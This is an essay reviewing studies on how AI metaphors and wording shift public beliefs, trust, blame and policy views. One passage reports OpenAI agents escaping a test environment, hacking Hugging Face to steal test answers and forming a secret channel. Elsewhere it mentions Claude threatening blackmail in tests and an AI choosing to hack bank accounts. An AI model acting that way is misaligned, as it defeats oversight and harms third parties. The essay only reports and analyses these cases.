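On a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable), participants rated how capable current models were of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The average was 2.76 among people who watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. Based on the published confidence intervals, the effect size (d) is about 0.4, roughly ten times the average for word-level frames in politics.

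Chen and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort the 40 capacities into three groups:

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Even people who watched the companion video mostly denied that models have emotional capacities, with a rating of 2.15, near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on these ratings compared with telling people nothing.

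The companion video contained much more than a metaphor. Its narrator said that talking to a model was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", that models learn to show empathy, and that they are "social and intelligent beings". It also showed the model as a robot, while the other videos used a plain box. Viewers who believed the narrator had good reason to give higher ratings. The instructions also asked viewers to draw on what they had just learned from the video, so some may have been repeating its claims.

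Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. The difference remained, so viewers had generalised beyond the narrator's examples. But a person who hears that a system cares about its users can infer, without any metaphor, that it has other feelings too. The result is good evidence that a content frame can change beliefs about AI minds.

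### More mind, less trust

The companion video made models seem more human-like (2.62 against 2.15 on a seven-point scale), but its viewers trusted models' outputs less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). The other two groups scored in between on trust, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. Critics of anthropomorphic language often warn that it leads people to trust AI too much, but the question here was about trusting results, and someone who would not rely on a companion's facts might still confide in it.

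People who watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, averaging 5.39 (tool) and 5.15 (machine), compared with 4.70 for people who watched no video. This is unsurprising for the tool video, which included tips for doing so. The machine video also made people feel more positive about models (4.98, compared with 4.48 for no video).

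### Do people rely on the answers?

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and they found no evidence that its effect had changed in nine months. This time the participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta.

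The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance. Half were correct, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then mentioned that the authorities had completely banned diving there. The measure of reliance was how often a participant chose the same answer as Theta:

| Group or type of response | Agreement with Theta |
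|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |
| Consistent responses | 85.2% |
| Self-contradictory responses | 62.3% |
| Correct responses | 70.7% |
| Incorrect responses | 79.7% |

The videos changed agreement by about two points at most, which could easily be due to chance, while a contradiction in the response reduced it by 23 points. People agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong than when it was right, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had picked questions that few people could answer, and some of the wrong responses may have matched common misconceptions.

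The one exception was the group that had watched the machine video. Their agreement fell from 87.3% for consistent responses to 57.1% for contradictory ones, a drop of 30 points, compared with about 20 in the other groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a machine may keep people vigilant. The video's content could also explain the larger drop, because anyone who has learned that a model picks each word by probability has a reason to expect contradictions.

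Theta's contradictory responses were right half the time, so greater vigilance would not have made these participants more accurate. Vigilance would help more in ordinary use if contradictory answers there are usually wrong.

Using the system may also weaken the effect of a message about it. Companion viewers who rated Theta's kind of system before answering the questions gave it an average of 5.83 for cognitive capacities, while those who answered the questions first gave it 5.41. For tool viewers, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. However, the researchers had not specified this analysis in advance, and they found no overall drop across the four groups.

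### Human-like descriptions of products

The videos differed in both wording and content. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing wording alone in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch described the product in human-like terms, such as “knows”, “chooses” or “tells”, and the other avoided them.

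For each pair, a computer randomly gave one product the human-like pitch and the other the plain one. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, then answered one or both of these questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

On the question about personal trust, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%). The split was almost the same on the question about output. If we treat the choices as independent, the true share choosing the human-like description on personal trust plausibly lies between 49.6% and 52.4%, so any overall preference is small.

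Recommendation systems and personal assistants were exceptions, with 56% of choices favouring the human-like version. Both preferences leaned the same way in a second round, which used a different kind of human-like language for each product. Only 43% chose the human-like version of a drone in the first round, but this preference did not recur. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions and those over 65 preferred plain ones, but these groups had only 26 and 37 members, and chance seems the most likely explanation.

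The study's design may have hidden some of the effect of wording. The two products in each pair did different things, and many participants chose on that basis. In the first round, for example, 81% preferred a shopping assistant called Shoppr to one called WardrobEase, which left few people whose choice the wording could change.

The plain pitches also removed the label "artificial intelligence". One described its assistant as "powered by automatic pattern matching", and a participant who did not recognise this as AI wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI. If human-like verbs raise trust and the label "AI" lowers it, the two effects could cancel out. Tech Monitor describes an experiment that makes this plausible. People rated a system as less trustworthy and less fair when researchers called it "artificial intelligence" than when they used other terms, and gave it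 the highest ratings when it was called a "statistical model". The system's task affected ratings more than its name did.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, compared two labels that companies and legislators might use. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then asked about three scenarios in which AI assisted a driver. Average blame on a five-point scale was 3.50 for the trustworthy system and 3.52 for the reliable one, although they had predicted that people would blame the "trustworthy" system less. The labels also made no detectable difference to how accountable people held the AI, how confident they were in using it, or how much they accepted the technology overall.

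Two of eight separate questions about acceptance did show a difference. People who read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that they would find the technology easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). With eight questions, the first result could well be luck. The second is more convincing, but these readers may have been repeating the guidelines they had read, which said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms". The experiment also had no neutral control.

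Other experiments on human-like cues have also had mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found that in several of them the cues had no significant effect on trust or affected it only under certain conditions.

### Is it better to call a chatbot a toddler?

A product's description may have a different effect once people have used the product. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues studied this in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) by hiring people to pose as a chatbot. This was before ChatGPT, when most chatbots worked poorly. The researchers first told participants that the chatbot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or gave them no metaphor. Participants then planned a holiday with it by text. The hired staff did not know which metaphor a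 participant had seen. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that the chatbot was human, which left 140 in the analysis.

Before the chat, people rated the expected usability of an AI described as a toddler or a teenager at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for one described as an executive or a professional and 2.99 for one presented without a metaphor. The modest metaphors lowered expectations, while the impressive ones barely raised them.

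After the chat, the order reversed. Usability ratings were 4.02 for bots described as a toddler or teenager and 3.58 for those described as an executive or professional. Willingness to keep using the service was 4.25 for the first group and 3.42 for the second, an effect size (d) of about 0.7. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people judge a system partly by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Warmth had a different effect, with people more willing to cooperate with a bot that had a warm metaphor.

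A modest metaphor also has a drawback. In another of their studies, people were more interested in trying systems whose metaphors suggested competence. The benefit of a modest metaphor also presumably depends on the system doing well. A capable human played every "toddler" bot, and a real bot that performed like a toddler would have confirmed the low expectations.

### Does making AI the subject of the sentence shift the blame?

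The grammar of a sentence can affect how much people blame a human. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment in which readers blamed a woman more for a fire when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Another team has replicated this result. If grammar works the same way for AI, a company could deflect blame by writing that its chatbot made a mistake.

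Petersen and Almor tested this with 122 students, who read about a system called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". The instrument version emphasised that a company had created and designed the system. The students then rated how responsible each party was, from 1 to 100:

| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
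|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average responsibility ratings hardly differ, and the company's is slightly higher in the agent version. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that agent wording made people hold the company less responsible. They base this on a statistical model that lets the effect of wording vary with a student's experience of AI. In that model, the coefficient for wording on its own estimates the effect only for people with almost no experience.

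In the model of the AI's responsibility, agent wording appears to have raised the ratings of less experienced students but not those of more experienced ones. The main coefficients in the model of the company's responsibility have the same signs. If the researchers coded the two versions the same way in both models, agent wording made the least experienced students hold the company more responsible, which is the opposite of the stated conclusion. The sample was also small, and the difference between the two ratings of the AI has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

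An earlier study of AI art found clearer effects. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, and much of the publicity credited the algorithm. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave about 320 people a story about a similar artwork. The story presented the AI as either an artist's tool or an artist itself, and the artwork either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breaching copyright.

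People who read the version describing AI as an agent gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who used the AI. The differences correspond to a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The agent version gave a full portrayal of an AI artist, so its effect may be larger than that of a change in grammar alone.

Changing what the AI does has a much larger effect than changing the grammar did in Petersen and Almor's experiment, where the AI's average rating moved by less than one point. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, average blame on a 100-point scale was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked the system to make money and it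 chose to hack, blame fell to 50 for the user and rose to 74 for the AI, which is a reasonable response to different facts.

Carro and Lagnado also tested a version in which the developer had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run them. People considered the developer a major cause of the losses, which led them to see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. Even when an AI chooses its own methods, people do not seem to hold it solely responsible.

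### Which outcomes move?

These are approximate effect sizes, calculated from the published averages, confidence intervals and test results:

| Outcome | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before a chat | Executive or professional v toddler or teenager | 0.8 |
| Perceived mental capacities | Companion video v other groups | 0.4 |
| Trust in outputs | Tool video v companion video | 0.4 |
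| Responsibility of an AI for an artwork | Agent v tool | 0.3 |
| Agreement with an AI's answers | Any two of the video groups | Under 0.1 |
| Blame for AI in a car | "Trustworthy" v "reliable" | 0.03 |
| Responsibility of an AI for bad medical advice | Agent v instrument wording | 0.02 |

Descriptions seem to matter most when people have little other information. Someone who has not yet used a chatbot has only its description to guess from when judging how well it will work, and most people have no independent way to check whether a language model has intentions. In contrast, participants in Chen and colleagues' study could read Theta's answers and notice the contradictions, and those in Inie and colleagues' study could consider what each product was for.

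How much information each description contains could explain much of the same pattern. A five-minute video or a story about an AI artist gives people more information than a few changed verbs. The chatbot metaphors are the main exception because they were only a few words long, but participants could reasonably take them as the designer's estimate of the bot's ability.

The companion video led people to see more of a mind in AI, but not to trust it more or follow its answers more. The common worry that human-like descriptions lead to over-reliance assumes that seeing more of a mind in AI increases trust, and that people who trust it more will follow its answers. The evidence comes from obscure factual questions after a single viewing, so the result may not hold for someone who asks a chatbot for emotional support every day.

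## Do descriptions of AI change judgements of risk and support for policy?

Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", wants writers to stop describing AI in human terms. In June 2026, she and the computing researcher Nanna Inie published a list of substitutes, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "goal" with "success condition", "chatbot" with "conversation simulator", and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator".

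Bender and Inie accept that some of these phrases are clunky. They mainly want writers to make people the subject of their sentences, as in "the students used ChatGPT" instead of "ChatGPT assisted students". In January, they had argued in Tech Policy Press that human-like wording oversells the technology and hides its builders' responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a similar argument about policy, warning that such wording can shift perceived agency away from developers.

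### The dispute over the Hugging Face attack

An incident that summer made this advice hard for writers to follow. A group of OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, they did it to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Olson (2026) reports in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the attacks ran from May to late July.

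On 29 August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in "plain English", which he also recorded as *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026). In the essay, which went viral, he described the agents as three successive "civilizations", named two of them Philip and Alexander, and wrote that many had sacrificed themselves for a shared goal.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". He thought it could distract people from OpenAI's lax security and lead some to conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. The economist Christian Catalini objected that "the model did not want to escape". He blamed the race between AI companies, which gives them a reason to neglect security. Olson also saw the essay as a distraction from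 OpenAI's failures, and complained that people call commercial AI companies "labs", as if they were neutral.

Patel replied that nobody could understand the agents' behaviour without words for intention and collaboration. More than a thousand of them had formed a secret communication channel and organised themselves into hierarchies, and they called themselves a "collective". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of the opposite danger, "insufficient anthropomorphism". In a post quoted in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), he argued that people who think of these systems as tools will imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are. An OpenAI researcher known as roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

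Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human-like terms because they help us predict what agents will do. He also denies that these terms excuse OpenAI. He argues that if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, we would blame their employer without first having to deny that interns have intentions.

He is right about whom we should blame, but this doesn't address the critics' worry about whom people actually blame. His claim about prediction is weaker. He counts both self-sacrifice and refusal to cooperate as evidence that the agents were human-like, so his theory can explain either behaviour afterwards but can't predict which to expect.

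Surveys of readers can test both sides' claims about the effects of wording, but not whether the agents formed a civilization. Critics expect human-like wording to make people blame the software and overlook the company, while defenders expect mechanical wording to make people underestimate the danger. If wording has little effect on readers, both worries are exaggerated.

### The same articles in two wordings

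Between January and May 2026, before Patel's essay appeared, Hou and colleagues tested the effect of wording. They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy, and wrote two versions of each, one describing the system in human-like terms and one in plain terms. In the plain versions, they replaced verbs such as "thinks" with ones such as "processes", or rewrote sentences so that people used the system to do something. They chose articles that were neutral about AI so that people would not be reacting to an argument.

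Of the 815 participants, 718 read one of the four resulting packets, each seven or eight pages long. Before and after, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers derived thirteen outcomes from the answers. These are seven of them, with the two technologies combined:

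| Outcome | Bayes factor in favour of no wording effect |
|---|---|
| AI replacing human workers (six questions combined) | 9.2 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 |
| What safety testing can achieve | 8.0 |
| The AI system's responsibility for harm | 7.3 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.1 |
| The developer's responsibility for harm | 6.4 |
| AI becoming as good as human teachers | 1.8 |

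Hou and colleagues treat a Bayes factor below 3 as inconclusive. By this standard, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive only for the question about teachers. When they analysed the technologies separately, with fewer people in each comparison, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems, and was inconclusive for the rest.

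On average, participants ranked the user as most responsible for harm, the developer or deployer next, and the AI system last, whichever packet they had read. The human-like wording did not noticeably shift responsibility from the developer to the AI, although its critics would expect it to. Petersen and Almor's experiment on a medical AI had also found almost no difference in the AI's average rating.

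However, these Bayes factors make the evidence look stronger than it is. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a particular alternative, so it depends on how large an effect that alternative predicts. Hou and colleagues assumed that, if wording mattered, its true effect δ would come from a bell curve centred on zero:

$$\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

For answers on a five-point scale, the standard deviation of this curve, τ, is 0.5. The alternative hypothesis therefore gives about a one in three chance that wording shifts the average answer by more than half a point. That would be a surprisingly large effect for changing a few verbs, and data that show no shift that large will favour "no effect" even if a small effect exists.

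When the researchers repeated the analysis with τ halved, the evidence favoured no effect on only two of the thirteen outcomes for language models and three for recommendation systems. They describe their results as generally consistent across these settings. This is true in the sense that the evidence did not come to favour an effect on any outcome, but it became inconclusive for most of them.

Based on the published averages and p-values, human-like wording raised agreement that humans may lose control of AI by about 0.03 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.14. The upper end corresponds to a d of roughly 0.2, so the experiment rules out a medium-sized effect but not one of d = 0.04, the average for word-level frames in politics. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require almost 10,000 people in each group.

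The subject of the articles mattered much more than their wording. Agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell in every group, probably because the later questions described more extreme possibilities, such as humans being unable to turn AI off. But it fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems, presumably because a program that recommends films seems easier to control than one that writes essays. The 0.37-point difference is more than twice the largest wording effect within the confidence interval.

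Hou and colleagues also checked whether people pick up human-like language from what they read. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. For the articles about language models, the data were about 18 times more likely if the wording made no difference than if it did. For the articles about recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive.

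About 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot, so many may have had settled opinions. The questions also referred to "AI systems", so every participant encountered the term that Bender and Inie most want to replace. And the human-like packets were much tamer than Patel's essay. They included an article that says nobody understands how models "think", while the essay tells a story in which named agents give up their lives for a collective.

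Patel's wording would be hard to test on its own, because replacing "sacrificed themselves" with a plainer phrase such as "stopped running" would change the content as well as the style. "Sacrificed" also conveys that the agents acted for the benefit of others, which is one of the most important facts in the story if it is true and a serious error otherwise.

### What a more alarming text changed

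The other 97 participants read the Doomsday packet, the study's content frame. It contained unedited excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

The table compares the average changes after this packet with those after the four others. All three questions used five-point scales.

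| Outcome | After the Doomsday packet | After the four other packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing can prevent problems | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday packet by comparing readers' answers before and after reading it, without a control group. This works reasonably well for the question about AI's effect on society, because they asked the same question both times. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

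Participants answered different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. Their scores could therefore change because the new questions were easier or harder to agree with. The four other groups help to rule this out for safety testing, because they answered the same new questions and their scores rose, while the scores of Doomsday readers fell.

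The researchers found no clear change in Doomsday readers' concern about loss of control, with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of no effect. But scores on this outcome fell in all five groups, and they fell least among Doomsday readers, whose packet was about AI that might escape human control. Compared with people who had read about language models, Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more concerned than their earlier answers would predict, with a margin of error of just under 0.2. The packet therefore probably did increase this concern, and the change of questions hid the increase.

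Even with these texts, the evidence favoured no change in how responsible people considered users and developers, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. A single reading session did shift answers about safety testing and AI's effect on society, so finding no effect of wording on those two outcomes is informative. We can't be as sure that the questions about responsibility were sensitive enough to detect a change.

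The researchers also report strong evidence that the Doomsday packet led people to use more human-like language in their own descriptions. But the Bayes factor they give is 2.7, which is below their own threshold of 3.

Hou and colleagues chose texts about risk for this check, citing an earlier American experiment, *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States* (2025) by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, as evidence that such texts can shape perceptions. That experiment also concerns content more than metaphor, because articles about AI's risks contain different facts from articles about its benefits.

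### Pandora's box and social progress

In Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and releases evils that nobody can put back. Calling AI a Pandora's box suggests that its harms will be irreversible and that it would have been better not to develop it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021) tested this frame in a nationally representative online survey of opinions about developing, funding and banning AI.

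People who read a "social progress" frame supported AI more than people who read a "Pandora's box" frame. This is better evidence about policy than Hou and colleagues provide, since it concerns what people want done about AI. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of metaphor. "Social progress" is a literal claim that AI benefits society, which gives readers a reason to support AI regardless of the metaphor in the other frame.

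A difference between responses to two frames also doesn't show which frame caused it. Someone who wants to warn people about AI would need to know, because the metaphor would be of little use to them if only the optimistic text had an effect.

Bingaman and colleagues paired the texts with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or with no picture. The pictures made no difference by themselves, but their effect depended on the accompanying text, perhaps because a frightening robot reinforces one message and seems out of place beside another. However, two texts and four picture conditions give eight combinations to compare, which makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance. The experiment does not establish that a picture of a killer robot will turn readers against AI.

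The experiment predates ChatGPT, so people's views may have changed since then. In 2021, many participants would have had little to draw on besides films and voice assistants, and a description should matter most when people have so little experience of AI.

### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises campaigners and non-profit organisations on their messages, has tested a wider range of descriptions. Its guide for advocates, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends saying that AI "echoes" the biases in its data and "amplifies" them. The institute's research included 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The others took part in interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey.

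In the experiments, each participant either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing. They then answered questions about AI, which the researchers combined into scores from 0 to 100. The methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* gives these results for the two recommended metaphors:

| Message | Belief | Change compared with reading nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75%, not significant |
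| Echo, with a passage about power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57%, significant only at the 10% level |

The FrameWorks Institute does not publish the average scores or their spread, so readers cannot convert these percentages to Cohen's d. If, for example, the control group averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a rise of 6.5% would be 3.9 points, or a d of about 0.2.

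These effects come from reading a whole message, and the metaphor was only one part of it. The amplification messages also explained that AI finds patterns in data, that it cannot recognise biased data, and that it can therefore cause real harm. Someone who read that explanation would probably agree that biased AI causes harm even if the message never used the word "amplify".

The results for the echo metaphor suggest the same conclusion. On its own, the metaphor had no detectable effect. The more successful version added that powerful people have most of the control in society and that AI reflects their interests. The institute concludes that the metaphor works when it is tied to social power, but the passage about power may have worked without the metaphor. The institute also does not report a direct comparison of the two versions, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

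Two messages in FrameWorks' third survey differ only in a few words. One says society's biases are "often echoed in AI results", and the other says they are "often amplified in AI results". The published results compare the messages only with reading nothing, so they don't directly test the effect of this wording. A third version with a plain phrase, such as "often present in AI results", would have made a good neutral control.

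The published results are also selective. Across the three surveys, the institute tested 32 messages, including four about amplification, but does not say which of those four produced the published figures. It gives no results for two other metaphors, one describing AI as shredding data and taping it back together and the other about mining data. Participants answered five sets of questions, so there were at least 160 possible comparisons with the control group. If none of the messages had an effect, about eight of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The graphs in the supplement, which cover only the messages that the institute recommends, mark five results as significant.

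The institute also has an interest in the outcome. Although it sells no product that depends on AI, its work is advising organisations on how to frame issues, and that advice is worth more if framing works. Its figures may still be right, but this interest makes it more important to publish the results in full, particularly for the messages that failed.

The most serious gap concerns policy. In the second survey, for example, people rated ten proposals, including a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm and a federal commission to regulate AI, but the supplement contains only the wording of these questions and no results. The guide reports that some interviewees brought up regulation and transparency after reading about amplification or power. That is a reason to run an experiment on policy support, but interviews with about a hundred people cannot show how much a message would change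 that support.

Neither FrameWorks nor Hou and colleagues tested "arms race", "superintelligence" or "normal technology", which are common phrases in arguments about AI policy. Their results may not apply to these phrases, which imply more about the world than "echo" or "thinks" does. For instance, a politician who speaks of an arms race with China also tells voters that there is a rival and that it may win.

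The most striking change in judgements of risk that the FrameWorks Institute reports occurred in focus groups and interviews. Some participants argued at first that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over human society, but they seemed reassured after reading that AI is a computer process that finds patterns in data and "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". The institute recommends this definition partly because it moves the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns" and towards harms such as discrimination.

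This is again an effect of content, since the definition makes a factual claim about consciousness. The claim probably should not have reassured anyone, because neither Clark's warning nor Yudkowsky and Soares's depends on AI being conscious. A person can accept that OpenAI's agents were unconscious and still be worried because they broke into another company's computers.

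## Do metaphors move lawmakers and governments?

The legislators who vote on AI bills may respond to metaphors differently from most people who answer surveys about AI, because legislators have advisers, party leaders and voters to consider and constantly hear from lobbyists.

### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random, that included an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

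Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

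The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that engagement was 28% higher with expert information, and 34% higher with a story, than with background alone. These are relative increases. If 10% of the legislators who received only background had responded, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for a story. With about 2,400 legislators for each kind of email, the margin of error on the difference between those two rates would be about 2 percentage points. Stories therefore did about as well as expert information, though either could be moderately better.

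The comparison with background alone is harder to interpret. Legislators who received only background could click through to an organisation's website, while the others could click on a story or fact sheet about AI. Part of the increase may come from offering a more relevant link.

Emails about ethics drew as much interest as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

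Clicking on a link does not show support for a policy, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. Other research suggests that a message can get policymakers' attention without winning their support. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, describes a study in which policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender mentioned their own experience of substance use. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

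A story is not a metaphor either. The account of Williams's arrest describes facial recognition literally, and it includes a fact legislators may not have known, that the software can send police after the wrong man. A metaphor would describe the software as something else, such as a confident eyewitness with poor eyesight. The story about China may have called the rivalry a race, but Schiff and Schiff did not send a matching version without that word. They were testing content frames, so their result is little evidence about the effect of metaphor.

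### Fifty-five analogies and five stages

The case that metaphors shape policy rests mostly on history. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, lists 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which he thinks they affect how societies develop and govern a technology:

| Stage | What a metaphor might do | One of Maas's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Attract engineers and investors | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped to sustain work on them after General Motors cancelled its model |
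| Research on the effects | Draw in particular disciplines | Comparing software code to legal text led more legal scholars to study code |
| Setting the agenda | Make an issue seem urgent | Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers stressed the injuries, an approach that worked less well against "killer robots" |
| Making policy | Favour some remedies over others | People compared nanotechnology to asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
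| Laws and courts | Decide which existing rules apply | People suing AI companies called image generators "collage tools" |

Maas also sets out what each of the 55 analogies emphasises to policymakers. Someone who calls AI a product will think of product safety rules, and someone who compares it to nuclear weapons will think of proliferation. These are reasonable inferences, not observations of what policymakers did after hearing an analogy.

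Maas's list also goes beyond metaphor, since it includes terms that many people mean literally, such as "software" and "labor substitute". The campaign against landmines likewise described real injuries. The only experiment on metaphor that Maas describes is the 2011 crime study, which he cites to show that a metaphor's influence has limits, since most people favoured enforcement whichever metaphor they read.

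In a lawsuit, each side chooses the comparison that suits the result it already wants. In the dispute over image generators, the people suing said that the models store compressed copies of pictures and mash them together. Others replied with a comparison that doesn't suggest copying, saying that a model is more like an art inspector who measures every picture. An analogy may still sway a judge, but a match between the ruling and the winning side's analogy would not prove that it did.

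### Did the image cause the decision?

For more than a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas writes that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Perhaps officials who pictured the internet as a place came to think soldiers should defend it. But foreign hackers were breaking into military networks, so officials may have wanted a command anyway and found the word useful for explaining why.

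The best evidence that the metaphor mattered would be internal documents in which officials with nothing to gain dropped their support for a civilian agency because of it. Historians could also look at countries that suffered similar attacks but didn't speak of a domain of war. If those countries were just as likely to put their armed forces in charge, the metaphor probably made little difference.

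Space was also a domain of conflict, yet the United States had no separate Space Command between 2002 and 2019, the period in which it created Cyber Command. Calling something a domain was therefore not enough to produce a command, although it could have been one of several causes of Cyber Command's creation.

Maas's example from the courts is easier to check, because judges publish their reasons and anyone can see whether they relied on an analogy. In the mid-2000s, American judges in cases about censorship by search engines tended to compare the engines to newspaper editorials. The law gives editors wide freedom to decide what to print, so the comparison favours the search company.

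But a judge can reach a decision first and then look for an argument to support it. More convincing evidence would come from a judge who followed the analogy to a result they disliked, or from an experiment in which judges ruled on the same facts after reading briefs with different analogies. Even an analogy chosen to justify a decision already made could affect later cases, because precedent may require other judges to reason about the same comparison to a newspaper.

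An analogy can also have legal force without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, American websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Maas explains that if courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may get some of this protection. If they decide that the chatbot provides the information itself, its maker could be liable for false or unlawful statements. The choice of category could be worth billions of dollars.

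### From "artificial" to "super"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake" when "it is not fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he said all American documents would use "super intelligence" from then on. In the same speech, he rejected international control of AI and promised to encourage it, "not rein it in".

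"Super intelligence" is a label rather than a metaphor, because it doesn't compare AI to anything. The term already meant an intellect that surpasses human abilities, and many people use it in warnings. Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), applies it to everything that fits the existing legal definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so even a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence.

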